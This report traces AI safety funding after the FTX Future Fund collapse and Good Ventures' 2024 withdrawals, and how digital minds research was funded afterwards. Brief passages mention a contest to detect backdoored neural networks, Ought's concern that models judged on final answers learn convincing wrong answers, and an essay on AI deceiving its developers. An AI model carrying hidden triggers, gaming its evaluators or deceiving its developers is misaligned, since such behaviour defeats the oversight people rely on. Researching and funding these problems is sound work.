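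She later decided she should not keep the remaining money (about $6,000) and spent months emailing the estate to offer it back. It did not reply, so she planned to give the money to an American food charity. She also wrote that everyone she knew was keeping their FTX grants and seemed confident this was fine.

The recipients known to have repaid money had all received more than $1 million. Outside AI, ProPublica (2022) promised to return the $1.6 million it had received of a $5 million grant, and reached an agreement with the estate a year later. Stanford University said it would return its gifts of about $5.5 million, which were mainly for pandemic research, according to Fortune (2023). The estate also sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which later settled. The estate may not have sought repayment of grants below some threshold between $33,000 and $1 million, but ARC and ProPublica volunteered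 to return their money, so their cases are weak evidence of where that threshold was.

### Eleven AI projects

The table below shows what happened to eleven AI projects with Future Fund or other FTX money. They include research nonprofits, a university group, individuals, prizes and a training programme. Most come from the fund's own lists and announcements, and the CAIS figure comes from the estate's court filing. Well-known recipients leave more records, so these eleven probably did better than the typical grantee and are a poor guide to the share of projects that survived.

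| Project | FTX money | What FTX paid | Replacement funder | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5M | Not public | $358,000 from the Future of Life Institute; $9M raised by Elicit | Changed: most staff moved to a company |
| ARC | $1.25M | All, later returned | Other supporters | Continued |
| CAIS | At least $6.5M | At least $6.5M | Not public | Continued |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1.5M | Not public | None known | No public record |
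| AI Impacts' expert survey | Up to $250,000 | Not public | None known | Finished before the collapse |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Not public | None known | Stayed in AI safety |
| Andi Peng | $42,600 | Not public | None known | No public record |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | Not public | None known | Ran before the collapse |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Not public | None known | Went ahead |
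| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 prize pool | Not public | Open Philanthropy, $49,500 | Finished, with smaller prizes |
| AI Worldview Prize | $15,000 to $1.5M per prize | Nothing | Open Philanthropy, $225,000 | Replaced by a smaller contest |

None of the eleven is known to have stopped because of the collapse, but some were lucky to have finished the funded work before FTX failed. ML Safety Scholars was a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers that same summer and published its first results in August. A clawback could still have hurt the organisers of both projects.

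The Trojan Detection Challenge was a contest to find neural networks that change their behaviour under hidden conditions. It went ahead at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that opened less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. It is unclear whether the prize money came from FTX in the end.

For individuals, the public record usually ends with the grant. Kwa stayed in the field and later joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do, but it is unclear whether he received all, some or none of the Future Fund's money. There is no public account of what Peng received or what replaced it. The same is true of Levine's $1.5 million, the largest academic grant in the table. Cornell could have absorbed the loss more easily than a new nonprofit could, but there is no public record of whether it paid for the work itself or returned the money as Stanford did.

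### Ought

The Future Fund's $5 million grant to Ought in May 2022 was the fund's largest known AI regrant. It was more than the combined total of the earlier grants to Ought listed in Longterm Wiki's *Unrestricted donation*: $525,000 in 2018, $1 million in 2019 and $1.6 million in 2020.

The fund gave the money for Elicit, Ought's research assistant, because it thought Elicit could help reduce the risks of advanced AI. Ought wanted people to supervise each step an AI system takes to reach an answer, because a system judged only on its final answers may learn to give wrong answers that look good. Elicit let Ought try this on the real task of finding and summarising research.

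In September 2023, ten months after the collapse, Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate public benefit corporation, a company that can take money from investors but also has a stated public purpose. Elicit had raised $9 million, and most of Ought's staff had moved there. Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit and kept shares in the company. Three directors with no stake in the new business approved the deal. The nonprofit would do very little for the next few years, but might resume its activities if Elicit made money for its investors.

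Ought's board explained the change as a way to raise funds and expand, and did not mention FTX. The collapse might still have contributed, because Ought had lost its most generous donor and was looking for money in a year when other longtermist groups were too. The only replacement grant on record, Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023), was for $358,000, while investors could offer 25 times as much.

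But Ought had been building a product for some time, and forming a company might have been the obvious next step even if FTX had survived. It is also unclear whether Ought lost any of the $5 million, since the fund had approved the grant six months before it failed. At most, the evidence suggests that the collapse may have made forming a company more attractive or brought it forward.

The work on Elicit therefore survived, but the reason for doing it changed. The board wrote that the company would share Ought's mission, but a company also needs customers, who may care more about fast, accurate summaries than about methods for supervising much more powerful systems. If customers' demands conflict with the safety research, the research no longer has an active nonprofit to support it.

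### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize, run by researchers at the nonprofit FAR AI and elsewhere, offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task was to finish the line "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead, because they had learned the saying better.

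The Future Fund had supplied the prize pool for the Inverse Scaling Prize, which *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) puts at $250,000. This would have covered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The contest closed on 27 October 2022. When FTX filed for bankruptcy two weeks later, entrants had finished their work but the organisers had not yet chosen the final winners.

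The organisers needed much less than $250,000. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that they received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, worth $55,000 in total, but no second or grand prizes. Open Philanthropy gave FAR AI $49,500 for the contest, about 90% of the prize money. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Inverse Scaling Prize* dates the grant to December 2022. In *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, the organisers confirmed that eligible winners would receive their prize money.

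The judges explained that they withheld the big prizes because no entry had shown convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world. The first round supports this explanation over the loss of funding. The judges awarded only third prizes in that round too, and its entrants had their results before the October deadline, when FTX still looked healthy.

The research seems to have lost little. McKenzie and colleagues published the 11 sets of test questions and proposed four causes for the failures, such as a model relying more on text it had memorised than on its instructions. Other researchers tested larger models on the 11 sets and found that performance began to improve again on seven of them. FAR AI later received several larger grants, including two in January 2023 totalling about $3.1 million. Open Philanthropy could rescue this project for less than $50,000 because the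 work was already done.

### The two worldview prizes

The Future Fund announced its AI Worldview Prize in September 2022, seven weeks before the bankruptcy. It wanted outsiders to test the beliefs behind its AI spending, and it stated those beliefs as probabilities. The main ones concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

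| The fund's belief | Its probability | An essay could win $500,000 by moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2100 | 60% | 30% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it, with extinction or a similarly drastic result | 15% | 7% or 35% |

Larger changes could earn up to $1.5 million, and smaller prizes started at $15,000. The fund would judge the essays itself, but to guard against bias it also planned a panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, who could award prizes to entries it had wrongly passed over.

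Some readers thought the prize rewarded the wrong thing. An essay showing that the fund should worry about a different aspect of AI, or that some other cause mattered more, would apparently win nothing. One reader pointed out that persuading the fund to cut its estimate of the risk from 15% to 1.5% would be very hard. Persuading it that solving the problem would cost ten times as much as it thought might be easier, and could affect its spending just as much.

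The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize was due to close on 23 December. After the collapse, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prize was now very unlikely to pay anyone. Some people had already published their essays, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts, whose "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" is on the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page. Others were still working on theirs. One person, who posted *Will AI Worldview Prize funding be replaced*, had spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned to spend five more.

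Ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy (2022) promised to run its own essay contest. It hoped to reassure people who had written for the Future Fund's contest and to preserve the value of their work, and it expected that they could easily adapt their essays. That same month, it paused most of its new longtermist grants. Open Philanthropy (2023) opened the contest in March 2023, calling it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's and acknowledging that the prizes were much smaller.

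The new contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, for a total of $225,000. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risks, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

The top prize had fallen 97%, from $1.5 million to $50,000. That figure overstates the loss to entrants, because the Future Fund would have paid its large prizes only for entries that changed its views substantially, and it might have paid very little. Open Philanthropy promised to award six prizes even if no entry changed its views. Someone who expected to write a good essay, but not one that would overturn a funder's beliefs, may have had a better chance of being paid in 2023.

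The line of research also continued, since both contests asked when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Open Philanthropy awarded prizes to people who disagreed with its worries. One winning essay argued that financial markets were not expecting AGI within 30 years. Another put the chance that AI systems would deceive their developers by default at less than 1%. Schukraft warned that the judges did not accept every argument in the winning essays and that other judges might have chosen differently.

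### Lost projects and changed research

People at Ought and in the worldview contests continued with much the same subjects under a different funder and with different incentives. Other work stopped altogether. The clearest known example, outside the eleven projects, is Korbinian Kettnaker's doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* reports that he had to leave the programme when his FTX funding fell through. He told Reuters that he had not realised at first that the news about FTX would affect him.

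Elizabeth knew someone who had quit a job and moved to another country, assuming FTX's money would always be there, and then had to pay to move back and start again. Even a full refund of the grant would not have undone that. Two people who received the same amount could lose very different things, depending on what they had given up to take it.

Cases like these are hard to count. There seems to be no public list of the grants behind the roughly $90 million that the Future Fund promised but never paid, so nobody can check how many of the projects found another funder. Several of the eleven projects in the table can be traced only because they had already finished or published something. A project that was due to start in the winter of 2022 and never received its first payment had no results to publish, and often no organisation to announce its closure. The people involved may have found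 other jobs, and the only record of their research, if there is one, would be a line in a list of grants.

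## What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024, and why?

Unlike FTX's grantees, the groups that lost Good Ventures' support in 2024 did not have to deal with a bankruptcy estate. On 14 June, Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared Good Ventures' short statement on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), and Dustin Moskovitz spent hours answering questions in the comments. His answers are the best public evidence of his reasons. Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) points out that the forum now shows his comments as anonymous because he has deleted his account. The replies usually make clear which comments are his.

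### The statement

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme, and it generally planned to keep increasing its grants in the areas it already funded. By default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term.

Good Ventures did not leave whole cause areas, though people have often described its withdrawals that way. One early reader of Berger's post thought Good Ventures was cutting animal welfare to spend more on AI. Another commenter replied that the farm animal welfare budget was not changing, that money from the dropped strategies would go to other strategies in the same programme, and that some of the exits were on the AI side. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*,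 estimated that Good Ventures still supplied more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

Even so, a cut that is small for a foundation can take away most of a grantee's budget. Open Philanthropy supplied about half the budget of Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of wild animals, and 80% to 90% of the funding of the Shrimp Welfare Project. The 5% also seems to count only money that Good Ventures was already giving, so it would hardly reflect fields that Open Philanthropy had been about to enter. One example is research on digital minds, which Berger described as a possible new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore.

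The foundation said it had grown too quickly. Over the previous couple of years, it had added many focus areas and strategies while working towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, fast enough to use up its money eventually. Each addition took time and energy from its leaders, which it had not planned for. It now wanted fewer strategies that its leaders believed in more. It wrote that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

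Open Philanthropy therefore had to weigh how much of Good Ventures' attention a grant would take, as well as how much money. Berger told readers that staff would now apply a higher bar to any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", meaning its leaders' time and attention. On this reasoning, a $100,000 grant that leads to weeks of argument can take up more bandwidth than a $5 million grant that nobody complains about.

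### What was on the list?

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes that Good Ventures dropped, but most of one can be reconstructed. Several grantees described their losses in reply to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024). Todd, who had helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, made his own list of the AI-related exits. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance and policy, answered questions about conservative groups in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, described its case in a fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024).

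| Sub-cause | AI safety? | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Yes | Confirmed by the funder | Berger named it in June 2024 |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Yes | Confirmed in part | Muehlhauser confirmed "some kinds" |
| Macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-term prospects) | Partly | Confirmed in part | Open Philanthropy announced a partial reopening in October 2025 |
| Rationality community building | Partly | Confirmed by the funder; limits reported by a grantee | Moskovitz's comments; Habryka |
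| Regulation of explosive growth | Yes | Reported by one observer | Todd |
| Outreach to high-school students | Partly | Reported by a grantee | Leaf, which runs such a programme; Todd |
| Wild animal welfare | No | Confirmed by the funder | An "exit grant" to New York University |
| Shrimp, insects and other invertebrates | No | Reported by grantees | Rethink Priorities, Shrimp Welfare Project and Arthropoda Foundation |
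| Gene editing | No | Reported by one commenter | No details |

The strongest evidence for any of the animal exits is on Good Ventures' own website, where *New York University* (2024) describes a $200,000 award to the university's Wild Animal Welfare programme as an exit grant. Wild Animal Initiative's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* confirms that Good Ventures would no longer let Open Philanthropy fund this work.

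The rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong, is interested in how to reason better. It took the risks of AI seriously very early, and many AI safety researchers came from it. According to Habryka, Good Ventures would not accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone, or any other project that did almost any rationality community building, even as a small part of its work. He found the exact limits confusing and thought the funders were still working them out. Todd also listed the Center for Applied Rationality, SPARC (a programme for talented students) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

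The end of funding for high-school work may have been separate from the June decision. Leaf's director attributed it to an Open Philanthropy policy against community-building grants aimed at minors.

The argument about conservative groups was the most heated. Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided policy work that was even slightly right of centre. One person replied "This is false", and others offered counterexamples: a Norwegian think tank, three grants to the Niskanen Center for work on immigration, and a 2021 grant for criminal justice reform to a project of the American Conservative Union. These don't settle much, because Habryka had meant American politics and the 2021 grant came well before the change. He then had a chatbot search Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and found no counterexample, but the search was rough and covered less than a year.

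Muehlhauser gave a narrower and more believable account. He said Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though the boundaries were fuzzy and might move. It still funded plenty of work that involved talking to Republicans. He also said that his team was short of good proposals, and that the funders it advised had "millions (maybe tens of millions)" available for them. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy no longer met most of the people who could do this work, because of its own earlier choices and those of Good Ventures. Both could be right, since people rarely start organisations they expect the largest funder to turn down.

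In late 2024, Good Ventures wasn't funding some work for reasons unrelated to its June decision. Todd listed this work separately. He included think tanks outside the United States that did not want to seem influenced by an American organisation, and political campaigns, which foundations cannot contribute to. He also included most work on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason), because Open Philanthropy had judged it to be below its funding bar.

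### How much of this was AI safety?

Three of the nine items belong to AI safety and three more overlap with it. The amount of money involved is less certain. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures granted about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so all the exits together came to less than $30 million, including the money for animal groups.

Open Philanthropy gave $64 million to AI safety in 2024 by the narrow count used earlier, so the limit of 10% within any focus area would be about $6 million. The real limit was probably higher, because the narrow count misses some grants, and money for the rationality community and high-school outreach may have come from a separate programme for bringing people into the field, with its own 10% limit. A loss of $5 million to $15 million a year seems plausible for AI safety and closely related work. The Future Fund had committed about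 $30 million to AI safety in 2022, so Good Ventures' withdrawal was almost certainly the smaller loss.

The Future Fund's collapse made money scarcer for everyone, but a strong project could still hope to win a grant from Open Philanthropy. When Good Ventures withdrew from certain topics in 2024, projects on those topics could not get its money no matter how strong they were, while projects on other topics might be growing.

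### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz wrote that he spent some energy on nearly every cause the foundation supported, and that this was much harder when he lacked conviction. For example, his political giving made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it enough to put up with the stress. Insect welfare cost little money, but after long thought he was still not convinced that it was a better use of funds than helping chickens, cows or pigs. The number of small areas like this kept growing, and he had deferred to Open Philanthropy's judgement "for a really long time, until it became too much".

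Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money. In 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed Moskovitz, and a public explanation barely helped. One commenter suggested giving a large sum to an independent organisation and letting it choose the grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but had given up on it for the same reason. His team had told him it was naive to think that critics would separate the organisation's choices from his.

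Some of this was about his own conscience, because he did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. He thought the rationality community invited this problem through "decoupling", the habit of judging an idea separately from its holder's other opinions. In his view, decoupling had become a kind of purity test that let in people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. Habryka replied that the community was very selective about whom it respected, and another commenter thought LessWrong was no edgier than the Effective Altruism Forum.

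Moskovitz said he had tried to deal with these problems one grant at a time. But he could not predict from a first impression which grants he would later regret, he did not have time to get to know every grantee, and he had disagreed with the results too often to leave the choice to others. "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either", he wrote. Since nobody could reliably pick out the troublesome grants in advance, he could either accept the trouble or drop the whole category.

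Moskovitz excluded categories that combined low conviction with what he called the "highest pain potential". Good Ventures could therefore stop funding work while saying that the decision did not reflect the work's value. Moskovitz thought the excluded areas were generally valuable in expectation and that digital minds might matter morally, but he worried that funding research on them would encourage the idea that AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He hoped another donor would fund the research and explain it to the public.

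The collapse of FTX also contributed to the withdrawals. When the Future Fund appeared, Moskovitz felt that the field was on its way to having many funders. After the fund disappeared, he became "quite fixated" on the lack of other donors. Even while it existed, having a second large foundation in the field had not protected his reputation, because outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. He also thought that the movement was becoming less attractive to other donors, and that this was connected to the areas he was leaving.

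### Was it about "PR risk"?

Many readers summed up these reasons as fear of bad publicity. That summary began with a guess by Habryka, who wrote that the couple seemed to have strong opinions about things that could hurt their public reputation, or that were "weird" in ways that might impose more costs on them. Moskovitz answered that this was basically right, taking the second half of the sentence to mean costs beyond reputation. He withdrew his answer when people treated it as an admission that publicity was the concern.

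He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as things he had less of than money. When commenters kept using the phrase, he wrote that he felt incapable of being heard correctly, asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing, and said he would stop. Habryka replied that he had never meant only publicity.

Habryka discussed the subject again on a 2025 podcast, which Aceso Under Glass summarised. He said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that a project now had to be obviously safe as well as actually safe, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts admitted that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record its own episode but sent a written response. In the LessWrong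 comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one reader collected Moskovitz's earlier statements and objected that Habryka had left out important parts of them in a way that made Moskovitz look bad. Habryka thought Moskovitz had confirmed the broad picture and was uncomfortable with what it implied.

Reputation was clearly a factor, and Moskovitz never denied it, but it doesn't explain well which areas he dropped. As one commenter noticed, almost all the hostile press about effective altruism in the previous year had been about AI risk and FTX, and Good Ventures was keeping its AI programme. Few journalists had written about shrimp or digital minds. He may have feared future stories, and another reader could easily imagine one about rich people in Silicon Valley spending millions on the welfare of robots that don't exist yet. Even so, a foundation that cared mainly about headlines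 would have had more reason to cut elsewhere. Moskovitz's own account, that he gave up the areas he least wanted to defend, fits his choices better.

### Habryka's objections

Habryka's main complaint was that Good Ventures had misdescribed its policy as a reduction in its number of priorities. Such a reduction could mean dropping biosecurity and keeping AI. Good Ventures had kept AI safety as a priority but ruled out particular methods, associations and conclusions within it. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, worked on AI safety and was still ineligible. He called this a blacklist, and wanted Good Ventures to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk or let Open Philanthropy do so.

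He argued that such a rule was especially harmful in AI safety because nobody knows yet which questions will matter. The people he knew who studied digital minds did so because they thought it would help the arrival of advanced AI go well. Their findings could affect practical decisions in AI control, for example, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, disagreed that the research was urgent. He thought people could work out most of it after human-level AI arrived, because that AI would make such questions easier to answer.

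Habryka's description of the policy was largely right. Moskovitz conceded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed", and he did not claim that everything he had excluded was bad for AI safety. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it seemed to do more good than harm. Habryka welcomed this explanation but thought the original announcement should have made it clearer.

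Habryka also thought that the cuts would drive away other donors. He believed that unusual work like that of LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had drawn Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (a co-founder of Ethereum) and Jed McCaleb (who made his money in cryptocurrency) to these causes. If so, a funder that avoids strange ideas to look respectable may end up with fewer allies. Moskovitz thought nearly the opposite, that a less strange movement could have built a much larger coalition, and he saw no good way to resolve the disagreement. The three donors are weak evidence for Habryka's side, because people put off by strange ideas are much harder to count than people attracted by them.

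He also argued that rich people can spend billions on yachts without justifying it, so Moskovitz could surely give money to good projects without defending each one. But grantees, unlike yachts, can go on to endorse candidates, and critics had blamed Moskovitz for Boudin over a grant made for an unrelated purpose.

Habryka's organisation had lost its funding, so he had an interest in the outcome. He also told Moskovitz that he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world", a view he expected the vast majority of readers to reject.

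### Speed and secrecy

Berger had apologised for the "negative surprise" to grantees, which made one commenter, Jason, worry that Good Ventures was leaving too quickly. He compared it to a mass layoff, for which American employers have to give more notice because the workers will all be looking for similar jobs in the same place. Similarly, when the main funder leaves a small field, every group in it starts looking for new donors at the same time.

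The animal groups whose grant terms are public had a fair amount of time before their funding ended. Wild Animal Initiative's last grant was due to run until mid-2026 and the Shrimp Welfare Project's until the end of 2025. There is no similar record for most of the AI groups.

The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over some of the work, but Berger's post named only digital minds, so a donor who cared about insects or conservative AI policy had to learn about the funding gap from comment threads. Jason later pointed out that the secrecy also affected people's careers, because someone who learns that the largest funder has ruled out their favourite topic might decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working on it.

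Moskovitz said he was deliberately withholding details because any detail gave people something new to attack. He meant effective altruists, who had been arguing with him about the boundaries in public and in private messages. "I'll choose to be less legible instead", he wrote. This spared him some arguments but made it harder for grantees to find the replacement donors he wanted them to have.

An anonymous commenter, citing only private conversations, claimed that at least some of Open Philanthropy's leaders had also wanted to drop these areas. Nobody has confirmed this claim. If it were true, the statement that Good Ventures alone made the decision would be incomplete.

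### The case for leaving it to other donors

Some readers thought the change was healthy. One commenter felt at first that things were going wrong, but after reading Moskovitz's explanations decided that projects should have funders who wholeheartedly believe in them. A reluctant donor is likely to leave at the first sign of trouble, and is a poor advocate in the meantime. The same commenter expected the best of the excluded projects to attract people who cared more about them, but worried that some great ones would suffer along the way.

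Moskovitz similarly argued that several donors could share the work of choosing grants, explaining them and answering critics, so that no one person would have to defend everything. One reader doubted that adding donors would improve the movement's image, because new donors might be less careful than Moskovitz. Some of FTX's rapid spending, for example, had embarrassed effective altruists who had no say in it.

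It was also unclear whether Open Philanthropy could serve these new donors. Berger invited them to get in touch and said his staff were still willing to recommend grants in the areas Good Ventures had left. Habryka advised any donor with more than about $200 million to hire some of those staff and set up a separate organisation, because he thought people at Open Philanthropy would find it hard to stop thinking about what Moskovitz wanted. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of other funders, not from any formal control, and that he would happily leave the board.

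All of this depended on donors, most of whom had not yet appeared. Habryka predicted that most of Open Philanthropy's staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial", but said it was a matter of judgement whether the change was "huge", as Habryka also claimed.

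## What became of the research Good Ventures dropped?

Digital minds research is the easiest to trace of the AI topics that Good Ventures withdrew from in 2024. Researchers in this field study whether AI systems could be conscious or matter morally, and how people should treat them if so.

Open Philanthropy had supported such work years earlier, on a small scale. Some time after July 2017, it recommended two grants in Montreal for a joint project on AI consciousness and "moral patienthood", which means having interests that matter for their own sake. Longterm Wiki lists $210,552 for the Université de Montréal (*Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*) and $237,931 for Mila, a machine-learning institute in the same city.

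The focus area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore would have given the field a regular budget, but they never opened it or published a figure for that budget. Most of the field's loss was money it might have received later, so few organisations could point to a cancelled grant.

### The donors who were already there

The first large gift came in May 2024, a month before Good Ventures' announcement. According to *Announcing a USD6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*, a New York University programme on the minds of animals and AI systems received $6 million. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, gave $5 million, and Polaris Ventures gave $1 million. The money is an endowment, so the university invests it and spends the returns. At a payout of 4% to 5%, it would provide $240,000 to $300,000 a year, enough for two or three researchers.

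Polaris, a Swiss nonprofit, is now called Macroscopic Ventures. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million across all its causes and lists early investments in Anthropic. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* gives a figure of up to $100 million a year, which includes investments as well as grants.

Both donors might have heard privately that Good Ventures was about to leave, but there is no public sign that they did. The university had started the programme in autumn 2022, and the donors probably would have supported it anyway.

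Eleos AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the possible sentience and wellbeing of AI systems, became tax-exempt in July 2024. Holdings' *Eleos Ai Research Inc* reports revenue of $762,000 and assets of $463,000. Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc* says the revenue is from 2024, lists an annual budget of $300,000 and reports that no funder supplied half or more of the money. A chatbot wrote Impala's summary, so the last two details are weak evidence. If the budget figure is right, Eleos raised about two and a half times its annual budget in the year that the field's largest potential funder ruled out funding the subject. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists Eleos among Macroscopic's past grantees.

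### What Rethink Priorities lost

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that works on animal welfare, global health and AI, had more funding at stake. Grantable's *Rethink Priorities*, a summary of American tax filings, lists $6.9 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024. That is 16% of the $42.5 million in grants it lists for the think tank from 2020 to 2024.

The real share may have been higher. Almost half of the $42.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds for many people. The filings don't list the original donors, and Open Philanthropy sometimes used donor-advised funds to pay for grants it recommended.

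In late 2024 a Rethink Priorities staff member wrote that Good Ventures' withdrawal had probably cost the organisation significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments. The writer expected some donors to stay interested for a year or two and worried about what would happen after that.

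Good Ventures had paid for much of Rethink Priorities' work on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months, so Rethink Priorities could see how much funding it was losing there. Its loss on digital sentience was less certain because it had to guess how much it would have received from a programme that Open Philanthropy had not yet started.

The research continued. Rethink Priorities reports that in 2025 its staff developed a Digital Consciousness Model and made the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds could exist by 2050. The model scores an AI system on more than 200 indicators drawn from 13 competing theories of consciousness. Current language models scored well above a 1960s chatbot but far below humans, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026). By June 2026 the team had also published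 a paper on the results and a report on the view that only living things can be conscious.

Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* sets a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and estimates that the organisation could use at least $9.3 million. The share that goes to digital minds is not public. Open Philanthropy still listed a grant for Rethink Priorities' global health team in 2025, so one team could keep Open Philanthropy's funding while others had to look elsewhere.

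### A funding call for digital minds

In May 2025, eleven months after Good Ventures' announcement, Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic opened a funding call as the Digital Sentience Consortium. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes the call as the first large-scale one specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

*Digital sentience funding opportunities* estimated that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time. There was no obvious way to train for the field, so the consortium planned to try many approaches and see which worked. It offered grants for applied projects, fellowships for researchers and stipends for people changing careers.

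Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* lists salaries of $55,000 to $100,000 a year for fellows paid through a university, and stipends of $80,000 to $125,000 for those paid directly. The fellowships lasted one to two years, so a researcher could leave another job with some security, which a small grant for a single paper would not have offered.

The Navigation Fund later transferred this work to the Astera Institute, which McCaleb also founded. Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on the neuroscience of conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. That is far more than anyone has announced for digital minds, but the money is for research on brains, which may help answer questions about AI only indirectly.

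Longview Philanthropy held a second round in 2026. In its *Request for Proposals*, Longview expected most project grants to start between $50,000 and $2 million, and raised the top direct stipend to $150,000. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* explains how its interests had changed. Longview wanted more work on whether AI systems could experience anything as good or bad, how far people can trust what models report about themselves, and how trade between AI agents might affect the agents' own interests. It had also become more interested in how society should respond if people come to believe that AI systems matter morally, whether or not they do.

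Moskovitz had hoped that another donor would fund this research and explain it to the public. Longview did some of both. It invited proposals for tracking public opinion and finding experts the public would trust, and it preferred open-minded work to advocacy for a particular view. It also looked for applicants who understood how digital minds relate to catastrophic risks from AI, which might reduce the confusion that had worried Moskovitz.

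Longview does not seem to have published a total for either round, so the consortium's grants are hard to compare with what Good Ventures might have given. Longview asked applicants for fellowships and project grants what they would do without the money. Their answers would be better evidence of the grants' effect than any total, but the answers are private.

The sequence of events shows how little of the early growth could have been a response to Good Ventures' exit.

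| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | New York University starts its programme |
| May 2024 | The Navigation Fund and Polaris endow it with $6M |
| June 2024 | Good Ventures announces its withdrawals |
| July 2024 | Eleos gains its tax exemption |
| May 2025 | The Digital Sentience Consortium opens its call |
| October 2025 | Good Ventures reopens to digital minds |
| July 2026 | Longview's second round closes |

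### Did AI companies replace the money?

Anthropic did more than any other AI company on "model welfare", the question of whether AI models have wellbeing that their developers should protect. It supported a 2024 report, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, and hired Kyle Fish to work on the subject. In 2025 it let Eleos, an outside organization, assess the welfare of one of its models. It also gave models a way to end distressing conversations and planned to have some of its research fellows work on model welfare.

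Other companies did less. Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness, and in 2026 Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind published a paper on how society might handle deep disagreement about it. Longview noted that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired people to work on these questions.

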